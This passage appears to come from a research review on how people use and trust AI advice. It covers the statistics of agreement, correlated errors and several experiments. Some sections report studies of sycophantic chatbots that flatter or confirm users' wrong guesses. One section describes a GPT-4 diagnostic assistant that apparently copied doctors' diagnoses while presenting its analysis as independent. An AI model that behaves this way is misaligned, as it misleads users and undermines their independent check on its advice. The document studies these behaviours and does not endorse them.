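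The trainee teachers were less confident with sequential presentation. The radiologists' answers point in a similar direction, since those who judged first were less likely to say that the AI had increased their confidence (3.0 against 4.3 out of 7, p = .1). However, when radiologists marked a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion less often with sequential presentation (6% of the time) than with concurrent presentation (11%). Those who had judged first may have been surer of their own answers in these cases, or they may have paid less attention to the AI's.

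They also found the AI less useful. They said it had helped with 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the concurrent group (p = .11), and rated it lower for speeding up their work (2.5 against 4.2 out of 7, p = .05). Yet both groups spent an average of just over three minutes on each image.

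## When is agreement with an AI a sign of being right?

In the concurrent group, the trainee teachers made smaller errors on pupils for whom their prediction matched the AI's. This would probably have happened even if the advice had influenced no one. When two sources are each right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, most of the answers they agree on are right. A person can therefore treat a match as evidence that her own answer is right. People also use agreement to judge how accurate the AI is, which is less reliable because it requires them to know how accurate they are themselves.

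### What a match implies

Take again the teacher who predicts whether pupils will pass or fail. Let *h* be the probability that she is right on her own and *a* the probability that the AI is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. Both are right with probability *ha*. Both are wrong, and so also match, with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*). The probability that a matching answer is right is therefore

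P(right | agree) = *ha* / [*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)].

With *h* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.8, this is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or 0.90. If the answers differ, exactly one of them is right. Among the earlier 100 pupils, the AI was right in 24 of the 38 disagreements (63%) and the teacher in the other 14 (37%).

Before she sees the advice, each of her answers has a 70% chance of being right. The AI agrees with 62% of her answers, and those have a 90% chance of being right. The other 38% have a 37% chance, so the average is still 70%. Learning whether the AI agrees doesn't make her more accurate unless she changes some answers, but it shows her which ones to reconsider.

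The same result is simpler in odds. The teacher's odds of being right are 7 to 3 and the AI's are 4 to 1. Agreement multiplies her odds by the AI's, giving 28 to 3, and disagreement divides them, giving 7 to 12. An AI that is right half the time has odds of 1 to 1, so its agreement doesn't change her odds. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, agreement would lower her chance of being right from 70% to 61%.

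A match is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers, because two wrong answers are then less likely to be the same. If the teacher had five grades to choose from and all wrong grades were equally likely, a grade she and the AI agreed on would be right 97% of the time. The actual figure would be lower because real mistakes tend to fall close to the true grade, and lower still if she and the AI tended to make the same mistakes.

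### Smaller errors without any influence

Suppose the teacher ignores the AI completely. She is still right for 90% of the pupils where her answer matches the AI's and only 37% of those where it differs. A researcher would find her far more accurate when she agreed with the AI, even though the AI changed none of her answers.

This also happens with grades. Suppose the teacher's and the AI's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The root mean squared error of her prediction is 0.85 points when both predict the same grade and 1.31 points when their predictions are two points apart. With a two-point gap, at least one of the predictions must be off by a point or more.

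The concurrent group's larger error after disagreement (0.99 points, against 0.80) is therefore what we would expect if people ignored the advice. It doesn't show that agreement improves predictions, and it gives little support to Wang and colleagues' recommendation that designers match AI systems to their users' abilities so that they disagree less often. An AI can agree with its user more often without being more accurate. If an AI copied the teacher's answers, it would always agree with her, but she would still be right about 70% of the matches.

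The sequential group's errors were nearly equal (0.80 and 0.82), which is harder to explain. Good use of the advice could narrow the gap. In the pass-or-fail example, after the teacher's switches, she was right in 87% of the final decisions that agreed with the AI and 60% of those that didn't, so the gap fell from 53 points to 27. Shared errors would also narrow it. The trainees and the AI probably shared some, because the second-term grade was a strong guide for both.

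### Judging the AI by how often it agrees

A teacher who won't see the final grades until June can't check the AI's accuracy, but she can count how often it agrees with her. If *A* is the share of initial matches, then *A* = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*). Solving for the AI's accuracy gives

*a* = [*A* − (1 − *h*)] / (2*h* − 1).

She and the AI agree on 62% of pupils. If she knows that she is right 70% of the time, she can work out that the AI is right (0.62 − 0.3)/0.4 = 80% of the time. But she has to supply her own accuracy, *h*, and if she is wrong about it, her figure for the AI's accuracy will be wrong too.

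| How often she thinks she is right | AI accuracy she infers |
|---|---|
| 65% | 90% |
| 70% (true) | 80% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 100% | 62% |

Overconfidence makes a good AI look worse than it is because the teacher blames it for disagreements caused by her own mistakes. If she thinks she is right 90% of the time, she will conclude that the AI is right in only 17% of their disagreements, when the true figure is 63%. She will then keep all her own answers and be right about 70 pupils out of 100, although she would have been right about 80 if she had copied the AI. Too little confidence makes the AI look better than it is. If she thinks she is right only 60% of the time, the formula gives the AI an impossible accuracy of 110%.

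Even a teacher who knows her own accuracy needs many cases to estimate the AI's accuracy from how often it agrees with her. Over 25 pupils, the number each trainee saw, an agreement rate near 62% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Dividing by 2*h* − 1 = 0.4 gives a standard error of about 24 points for the AI's estimated accuracy. If she could see the 25 final results, the standard error would be about 8 points. She would need about nine times as many pupils to learn as much from agreement as from results.

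She must also count how often the AI matched her initial judgements, not her final decisions. In *As Confidence Aligns*, participants' first and final decisions both agreed with the AI in 69% of cases, and in another 19% they disagreed at first and then adopted its answer. Someone who remembered only her final decisions would think the AI had agreed with her 88% of the time. The more she relied on it, the more accurate it would seem. This mistake is hard to avoid in concurrent presentation because she has no initial judgements to remember.

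People often underestimate an AI when they can't check it. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's advice and its highlighting of important words. The AI was right on 8 of every 10 reviews, but participants guessed that it was right on 5.8. They guessed that they had got about 6.5 right with its help, which was close to the truth. They therefore believed they had done better than the AI, when they had done worse.

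The participants could learn little about the AI's accuracy from how often it agreed with them. The study's averages for final agreement (66%) and switching (31%) imply that their initial judgements matched the AI's on roughly half the reviews. If errors were independent, an AI that is right 80% of the time would match someone that rarely only if the person was close to guessing, and agreement with someone who is guessing provides almost no information about the AI.

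The quarter of participants with the lowest accuracy gave the lowest estimates, averaging 4.7 out of 10, while the most accurate quarter averaged 6.9. He et al. suggest that less competent people underrate the AI and so rely on it too little. However, they ranked people by their accuracy with advice, so anyone who thought poorly of the AI, for whatever reason, would have rejected its mostly right answers and ended up near the bottom.

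More recent evidence is indirect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from images whether someone was over 21, with a recommendation from an AI. The AI was right 80% of the time when it recommended "under 21", but two groups with different amounts of information estimated 62% and 58%. It was right 73% of the time when it recommended "over 21", and the groups estimated 71% and 65%. These participants also underestimated the AI, but the figures don't show whether disagreement was the reason. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people whose scores differed more from an AI's were slightly more likely to believe that the average person does better than the AI (a correlation of 0.18). Disagreement may have lowered their opinion of the AI, or they may have departed from its scores because they already had a low opinion of it.

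### Varying agreement while keeping accuracy fixed

To test whether agreement itself changes people's view of an AI, researchers have to vary how often it agrees without changing how accurate it is. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, did this with a task about speed dating. Online participants saw 22 facts about a speed dater and their date and predicted whether the speed dater wanted to meet the date again. They then saw a simulated model's prediction and could revise their own.

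For each of the first 20 dates, at least 80% of people in a pilot study had given the same answer, with high confidence. The majority was wrong on 6 of them. Lu and Yin randomly assigned 301 people to models that matched the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates, and made every model right on 14 of the 20. Participants never learned the right answers. All three models then made the same predictions on ten harder dates.

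On these ten, people who had seen more agreement switched to the model's answer more often (p = .006). Reliance rose whether the model was right or wrong. They also thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable, and reported trusting it more (p < .001 for each).

The design made agreement a particularly bad guide. The model that always matched the majority made the same six mistakes, so its agreement added nothing to the majority's 70% chance of being right. Participants relied on this model most, although they could learn the least from it. The model that matched on only 8 dates could reach 14 right answers only by being right about all 8 and about all 6 that the majority got wrong. Whenever it agreed with the majority, the majority was therefore right, and only its disagreements could have corrected anyone.

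In a second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 dates that the model had been right about either 50% or 80% of them. People relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect. The agreement rates were closer together this time (50% and 80%), so an effect would have been harder to detect. But among people told that the model was 80% accurate, those who had seen more agreement switched slightly less. That difference could be due to chance (p = .166), although the effect of agreement did depend on the model's accuracy (p = .029).

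The formula can explain such a reversal. A person who knows the AI's accuracy can use agreement to work out her own:

*h* = [*A* − (1 − *a*)] / (2*a* − 1).

If a model is right 80% of the time and agrees with a user 80% of the time, she can infer, assuming independent errors, that she is always right. If it agrees with her only 50% of the time, she was guessing and should follow the model. If the model is right only half the time, she can't infer her own accuracy from agreement, and in that case agreement made little difference to reliance. Lu and Yin similarly suggest that people who often disagree with an accurate model may start to doubt their own competence.

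The third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. That confidence should affect how much they trust it. If a teacher is 95% sure of an answer and her confidence is accurate, a matching answer from the AI multiplies the odds that the AI is right by 19. If she is 55% sure, it multiplies them by only 1.2. A disagreement divides the odds by the same amounts, so she should lose most of her trust in an AI that contradicts her on an easy case.

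People followed this only in part. Confident disagreement reduced switching when people had also been confident about the dates on which they agreed with the model (p = .002). It made no clear difference when they had been unsure about those dates, although the formula implies that it should have. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when an AI contradicts something they are sure of. The evidence here is weaker than for the earlier results. Because the treatment affected how often participants agreed with the model, the analysis kept only the 308 of 402 who had agreed with it on at most 8 of 12 dates. Selecting participants by something the treatment had affected may have undone some of the randomisation.

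### Agreement on hard cases

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect on reliance. (Homophily is the tendency to favor those who resemble oneself.) Its 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. The researchers trained two models that were each 66% accurate overall but gave opposite predictions for certain hard cases. On ten of these cases, the system chose which model's prediction to show after the participant had answered, so that it agreed with the participant on 9, 5 or 1 of the ten. Only some participants learned the true outcome after each case.

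In a later set of 15 cases, the amount of earlier agreement had no clear effect on how often people's decisions matched the AI's. Without feedback, people who had seen the AI agree with them on five hard cases switched somewhat more often than those who had seen it agree on one, but agreement on nine did not clearly increase switching further. The researchers suggest that people who nearly always agreed with the AI may have found it redundant. Outcome feedback had a larger effect, reducing reliance on the AI. Among people who had seen little agreement, final decisions matched the AI's 76% of the time without feedback and 66% with it.

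These results don't contradict Lu and Yin's. Participants got only 45% of the hard cases right, and when a person is right about half the time, agreement with them is almost no evidence of the AI's accuracy. Participants also had information besides agreement, because the researchers showed them a probability with each case and had explained that the predictions were well calibrated, meaning that these probabilities matched how often defendants were rearrested. Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and people who now use AI daily may have firmer views that a short session would not change.

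Without feedback, people were more confident in their own predictive ability when the AI had agreed with them more often. Their confidence was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale after agreement on five hard cases than after agreement on one (p < .01). Agreement on nine may have added another 0.17 points, but the evidence for this was weak. With feedback, Fogliato and colleagues detected no effect on confidence.

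The gain in confidence was unjustified because the system had picked predictions to match or contradict the participant without regard to the outcome. A match was therefore no evidence that the participant was right. Only someone who saw the outcomes could discover this.

### Confidence after a match or a disagreement

He and colleagues also used a five-point scale to measure confidence before and after the advice on each hotel review. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 when the AI agreed with the initial judgement and fell by 0.42 when it disagreed. The 0.38 rise matches the rearrest experiment by coincidence.

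| What happened | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|
| AI agreed with the initial judgement | +0.38 |
| AI disagreed and was right; person switched | −0.34 |
| AI disagreed and was right; person kept own answer | −0.48 |
| AI disagreed and was wrong; person switched | −0.23 |
| AI disagreed and was wrong; person kept own answer | −0.41 |

It is reasonable for confidence to rise somewhat after a match and fall somewhat after a disagreement. The pass-or-fail teacher's chance of being right goes from 70% to 90% after a match. After a disagreement, it falls to 37% if she keeps her answer but only to 63% if she switches. Confidence should therefore fall much more when people keep their own answer than when they switch. In the hotel experiment, it fell only slightly more. People who switched may have felt unsure because they thought the AI was right less than 60% of the time. The experiment's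 figures are averages with wide variation between decisions, and He and colleagues didn't test the differences between the rows.

When the AI disagreed with people, their confidence fell by similar amounts whether the AI was right or wrong. It fell most among those who wrongly kept their own answer, but almost as much among those who rightly kept theirs. These confidence ratings can therefore show that a disagreement occurred, but are little help in telling who was right.

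Feedback on an AI's advice can mislead people if the cases aren't typical. In a study by He and colleagues, three of the four groups did a "debugging" exercise between two sets of ten reviews. Participants examined eight of the AI's decisions, corrected the highlighted words where they seemed wrong, and learned whether the advice had been right. The AI got half of these eight reviews wrong, compared with two in ten of the others. Afterwards, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy were no better, and they switched to its answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%. Their own accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. These changes did not differ clearly from those in the group without the exercise, so the exercise may not have caused them. But someone who took the eight reviews as a fair sample would have had good reason to rely on the AI less.

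People may also become more confident over a session because they used an AI's advice, as well as because it agreed with them. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) randomly assigned people to receive or not receive an AI's advice. Receiving it increased their confidence in the AI, and people who relied on the advice more also gained more confidence in both the AI and themselves.

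### Agreement on the reasons

A person and an AI can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose the teacher predicts that a pupil will pass because the pupil's term grades are good, while the AI's prediction depends mainly on the parents' education. They agree about this pupil but will disagree about a second pupil with good grades and less educated parents. From the first match alone, she can learn little about how well the AI will do on the second pupil. Wang and colleagues' measure of consistency compares only the predictions, so matching predictions count as full agreement even when the reasons differ.

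People may not expect AI models to make the same prediction for different reasons. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), three of the learning-science experts asked about this couldn't imagine it happening with models of the same design. The experts accepted such differences more readily from human teaching assistants, even when the information was identical.

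Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two kinds of agreement in personal and moral dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. The 121 participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values. For each dilemma, the researchers used the answers to identify which of two competing values mattered more to the person and which option that value favored. Three AI advisors then gave their recommendations. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, they would argue as follows:

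- The fully aligned advisor recommends the party because being there shows care for the friend.
- The decision-aligned advisor recommends the party because it will strengthen the person's reputation.
- The reason-aligned advisor recommends staying home because a lasting friendship doesn't require overextending oneself.

When asked which advisor they would most like to consult across eight dilemmas, participants chose the reason-aligned advisor 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-aligned one 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an advisor to offer an alternative that is still based on what they care about.

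However, participants never said what they would do themselves. The study inferred their preferred option from the questionnaire, and someone who values friendship may still want to stay home and prepare. For her, the "reason-aligned" advisor agreed on both the decision and the reasons. The 40% therefore shows a preference for advice that used people's stronger value to support the less expected option, but not necessarily for being contradicted. These dilemmas also have no checkable right answer, so the study measures which advice people want, not when agreement means they are more likely to be right.

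The preference for the reason-aligned advisor did not last when participants chose advisors for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. Compared with the earlier choices, preference shifted by 12.9 percentage points from that advisor towards the fully aligned one (p = .001), and there was no clear favorite. Participants couldn't see what the advisors would recommend for the new tasks, so they had to guess from the earlier dilemmas. They declined all the advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about drafting a message, and 38% of choices about letting an advisor act for them.

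## What does agreement mean when the opinions are not independent?

The pass-or-fail teacher is right about 90% of the pupils on whom she and the AI agree, but only if their errors are independent. In practice they often won't be, which makes agreement more common and less informative. She and the AI use the same records, so a good second-term grade that was a fluke may mislead both. A chatbot may also receive her answer before it gives its own, and several AI models trained on similar data may all make the same mistake.

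### Shared mistakes

Suppose the teacher is still right about 70% of pupils and the AI about 80%, and let *q* now be the share of pupils they are both wrong about. The teacher alone is wrong about 0.3 − *q* and the AI alone about 0.2 − *q*, so both are right about the remaining 0.5 + *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(right | agree) = (0.5 + *q*) / (0.5 + 2*q*).

In the earlier example, where the errors were independent, *q* was 0.06. The table shows how the results for 100 pupils change as the two share fewer or more of their mistakes.

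| Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree | AI right when they disagree | Most she could get right by choosing between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% | 60% | 100 |
| 6 (independent) | 62 | 90% | 63% | 94 |
| 15 | 80 | 81% | 75% | 85 |
| 20 | 90 | 78% | 100% | 80 |

When she and the AI are both wrong about 15 pupils, agreement raises her chance of being right from 70% to only 81%. Disagreement becomes a better reason to switch to the AI's answer, because she also makes most of the AI's mistakes. She also has less to gain from the advice. Even if she always chose correctly between the two answers, she would get 85 pupils right, compared with 94 if the errors were independent.

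A teacher who judges the AI by how often it agrees with her would draw the wrong conclusion. If she is right about 70% of pupils and the AI agrees with her on 80%, the earlier formula, which assumes independent errors, puts the AI's accuracy at (0.8 − 0.3)/0.4 = 125%. That is impossible, since even a perfect AI would agree with her only on the 70% she gets right. If she knows her own accuracy, such a result is a sign that the two share mistakes.

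Treating overlapping information as independent is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives its cost for numerical estimates such as grades:

expected squared error = 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

Each τ is a precision, which is 1 divided by the average squared error. τ₀ is the precision of what the person knew beforehand, τ_H of her own estimate and τ_A of the AI's, while λ measures how much the two estimates overlap. Suppose she knew nothing beforehand, both estimates have an average squared error of 1, and λ is 0.5. She expects averaging the two to reduce her average squared error from 1 to 0.5, but it only falls to 0.75.

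Advice can also make her estimate less accurate. If the AI's estimate is her own plus random noise, with a squared error of 4 and λ = 1, she will give it a fifth of the weight and her squared error will rise from 1 to 1.12.

### When the AI receives the doctor's answer

A random forest that uses only the pupil's record makes the same prediction whatever the teacher enters. A chatbot's prediction might change, because the teacher's answer can become part of the text it responds to. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, an experiment with 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine.

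The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they proposed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and listed up to three next steps. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with written instructions. It gave five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, and could then compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both.

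The researchers randomised the doctors by session, with up to five in each. In the AI-first group (27 doctors, 108 cases), the doctors pasted the case into the system and had its analysis from the start, as in concurrent presentation. In the AI-second group (43 doctors, 146 cases), they first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise after reading its response. Physicians who didn't know which group the answers came from scored them on a 19-point scale.

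| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups scored clearly higher than doctors with conventional resources. However, the 75% comes from the AI-second group's initial answers. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the rise from 75% to 82% may have come simply from reconsidering the answers.

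The two orders did not differ clearly in overall score (3.0 points in favour of AI first, 95% interval −1.7 to 7.6, p = .22). The researchers planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9% better (p = .026). That test seems to have treated each case as independent even though most doctors contributed several, which would make the result look more certain than it is. On the same decisions, seeing the AI's analysis raised the AI-second group's scores in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

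Neither group did better than the AI alone. The AI's score is 87% in the paper's results but 90% in its abstract. The 90% is probably a rounded median, since a median of 89.5% appears in the discussion, while the other scores in the table are averages.

The model was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suspected that it wasn't doing so and checked 58 cases, 29 from each group. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of cases in the AI-second group and 3% in the AI-first group. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of AI-second cases and 24% of AI-first cases.

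Doctors in the AI-first group gave no diagnoses before seeing the AI's. According to the paper's methods, the researchers instead compared the AI's lists from both groups with initial diagnoses from doctors in the AI-second group. The 3% for the AI-first group therefore measures how often the AI listed all three of a doctor's diagnoses without having seen them. It is a suitable baseline for the 48%, and the gap is too large to be a coincidence. But the sample covers only two of the six cases, and the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data.

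When the AI copies a doctor's three diagnoses into its list of five, it has room for only two new ones. This may be why the AI-second group did worse on the final decisions, but the doctors may also have been reluctant to give up answers they had already written. Scoring the AI's lists from the AI-second group could have tested the first explanation, but the score for the AI alone comes only from AI-first cases. Nearly all the doctors in both groups agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, though in the AI-second group some of that confidence came from seeing the AI repeat what they had written.

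The teacher's example shows how copying makes a match weaker evidence that she is right. Suppose the AI would disagree with her about 38 pupils, but copies her answer for half of them. They now agree on 81 pupils instead of 62, and she is right about only 63 of the 81, or 78%. The AI's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, because copying replaces more of its right answers than its wrong ones. When the AI still disagrees with her, it is right 63% of the time, as before.

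Software could prevent this copying by sending the model the case alone, storing its answer and showing it after the person has answered. This keeps the benefits of an initial judgement without relying on the model to ignore something in its input. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a procedure that goes further, in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides if they differ. If everyone's errors are independent and both people have accuracy *p*_H, the procedure's accuracy is

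*p*_H *p*_AI + *p*_H²(1 − *p*_AI) + *p*_H(1 − *p*_H)*p*_AI.

With two teachers who are each right 70% of the time, this is 83%, the same as the teacher achieved by using the AI's advice herself. But judging separately doesn't prevent mistakes that come from using the same records. Suppose the first teacher and the AI are both wrong about 15 of 100 pupils, both right about 65, and disagree about 20. If the second teacher settles 70% of those disagreements correctly, the number of correct judgments rises to 79, one fewer than the AI gets right alone.

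### Chatbots that side with their users

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how it affects people trying to find something out. They asked 557 people to discover a rule about sequences of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. After the first round, the sequences came from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1.

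| Chatbot's next sequence | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Model's own choice, without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, although 94% of them were wrong. A fifth version was told to praise participants but was not told how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule.

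Batista and Griffiths explain why even a careful reasoner would be misled. Suppose someone guesses that the numbers must be even and go up by two, and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. Random even numbers would rarely form such a sequence, so someone who thinks the example is random will take it as strong evidence for the guess. But the chatbot chose the example to fit the guess and would have done so whether the guess was right or wrong, so the example is no evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that such examples leave beliefs unchanged when averaged over the guesses people might make, even though each person grows surer of their own guess. The same applies to a teacher who suggests that a pupil will fail and asks a chatbot for supporting facts. She can learn little from the list about whether she is right, even if every fact in it is true.

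The task was abstract, with nothing at stake. About 16% of people given random sequences left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the 56.8-point fall may be somewhat inaccurate.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement (the "objective" version), one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the ordinary version had no special instructions. Without any pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54% on general-knowledge questions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to factual questions, final accuracy was 82% for the objective version, 60% for the ordinary one, 45% for the mildly sycophantic one and 9% for the strongly sycophantic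 one. In a separate test where the user only suggested a wrong answer, all four gave up a right answer just 3% to 10% of the time. A model's agreement may therefore be weaker evidence that a user is right when the user has pushed hard for it.

Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Average trust was 3.73 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.26 for the ordinary one. Making the model more sycophantic than usual did not clearly raise trust further. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale and did not differ clearly between versions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the ordinary one. The evidence for an overall difference between versions in how often this happened was borderline after a correction for multiple tests (p = .056).

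Policy opinions have no right answers, so this experiment can't show whether people's confidence was justified. In a second study, 198 people revised emails after feedback from the chatbot. Their writing, as scored by another AI model, improved by similar amounts with all four versions of the chatbot.

The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed, so lower trust in the objective version may have been a reaction to how it disagreed. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) varied tone and agreement separately in a study of 224 people. Agreeing with the user's opinion raised trust when the chatbot's tone was neutral but lowered it when the chatbot also paid compliments, apparently because the agreement seemed less authentic. People may discount agreement when they notice that the chatbot is trying to please them, but they don't always notice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases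 Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who used a sycophantic model rated it as more capable and more moral.

The largest of these experiments found less reason for concern. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave AI advice to 1,500 people in 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, although most of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. More sycophantic advice weakened this effect. Participants did not prefer greater sycophancy.

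These results are compatible, because a chatbot that sometimes copies its user can still supply information. The AI that repeats the teacher's answer in half of their disagreements is still right about 75% of pupils, so she would do better copying it than ignoring it. In the number task, by contrast, the chatbot's examples depended on the person's guess and added almost no information. Conlon and Schwardmann's main result is stronger evidence that sycophantic advice can still change people's minds than that following it is safe, because moving people away from their first opinions doesn't always make them more accurate.

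### Advice from several AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs on one of three predictions: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. Each person judged 50 cases, first alone and then with the advice. The AIs were decision trees taken from one random forest, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%). Participants were right 64% of the time before any advice.

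In two of the tasks, people were more accurate with advice from three AIs than with advice from one. Average final accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and the median rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. Three AIs had no clear advantage over one in the reoffending task, and five were not clearly better than one in any task. In a follow-up with 88 more people, giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational style made no clear difference to accuracy or reliance.

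People relied heavily on how much the AIs agreed with each other. The table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer after initially disagreeing with it.

| AIs for and against the majority's answer | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
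| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

If the AIs' errors were independent, only the majority's margin would matter. Each AI that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 7/3, and two opposing votes cancel out. A 3–2 or 2–1 majority is therefore exactly as strong evidence as one AI's answer, and a 4–1 majority is as strong as a 3–0 one. In all three tasks, people followed the narrow majorities less than they followed a single AI, and 4–1 majorities less than 3–0 ones. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test these particular differences, which are between separate groups of people, but the pattern suggests that people gave visible dissent more weight than they should have.

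Even good independent advisors often disagree, so a user who treats every split as a failure will reject a lot of good advice. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisors will dissent about 61% of the time. When advisors are each right less than 80% of the time, adding more eventually makes dissent from at least two advisors more likely than a correct majority. If each is right 70% of the time, this happens at 14 advisors.

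Unanimity can also mislead in the opposite direction. If five independent AIs, each 70% accurate, all contradicted a typical participant, they would be right about 97% of the time. In the income task, people switched in 88% of these cases but ended up right in only 56%. The AIs were therefore right in at most 68% of these cases, even counting them as right in all of the 12% where people didn't switch. That figure rests on 28 people and probably only a few cases each, but it is far below 97%. The trees were trained on the same data and probably shared many errors. When all five were wrong and the participant had been right, people kept their own answer only 20% of the time.

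Five AIs were no better than three. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that near-even splits confused people, which is plausible, but shared errors may also help explain the result, since extra advisors add little if they repeat the same mistakes. Unanimous panels were highly accurate overall, probably because unanimity was most common on easy cases, where participants had usually found the right answer themselves. Unanimous panels are less reliable in the cases where they contradict the participant.

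People's confidence changed with the same cues. In the income task with three AIs, it rose from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the AIs were unanimous and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when they were split.

Tsuchiya and Baba did not vary how many errors the AIs shared, so their experiment can't establish whether people discount advisors that tend to be wrong together. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments with other kinds of evidence in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. If people do the same with AI, they will be too confident after asking several similar models, or one model several times. To test this, researchers could give people two AI panels of equal accuracy, one whose members share most of their errors, and explain the difference to half of the participants. Participants who understood the difference should switch less often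 after a unanimous answer from the panel with shared errors.

Users who never learn the right answers can still look for signs of shared error. Three independent AIs that are each right 70% of the time should be unanimous in only 37% of cases. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for when a panel disagrees less than would be expected from its members' accuracy, after allowing for easy cases and for differences in accuracy between advisors. It is hard to make these allowances without some cases where the answer is known.

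## Why do people keep some trust in an AI they disagree with?

Trainee teachers in both groups rated their trust at about 6 out of 7 when their decisions matched the AI's. When the decisions differed, the average ratings were 4.41 in the concurrent group and 4.12 in the sequential group. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust is resilient because both averages are above the midpoint of 4. They attribute this to a stable disposition to trust automation, but they didn't measure this disposition, and several other explanations fit the same averages.

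### A disposition to trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) explain this by dividing trust into three layers, based on their review of 127 experiments on trust in automation from 2002 to 2013. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how much is at stake. Learned trust comes from experience of the particular system. A teacher may tend to trust computers, trust them less when a grade decides a scholarship, and trust this system more because it did well last year. *Trust in AI Revisited* warns that frameworks borrowed from research on automation are still largely theoretical and have not been sufficiently tested for AI.

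Disposition seems to matter when advice conflicts. Pearson and colleagues (2016) gave 126 people conflicting advice from a person and an automated tool, and participants' dispositional trust correlated with their trust in both. Such a correlation explains why some people trust more than others, but not why the trainees' average was about 4 rather than 2. A stable trait also can't explain why trust was more than a point and a half lower when the AI disagreed, since the trait doesn't change with the AI's advice.

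Researchers could test this explanation by measuring people's disposition to trust before the task. If this disposition makes trust resilient, people with high scores should lose less trust than others when the AI disagrees with them. If they only give higher ratings throughout, disposition affects the level of trust but not its resilience.

### Reasons to trust advice that one hasn't followed

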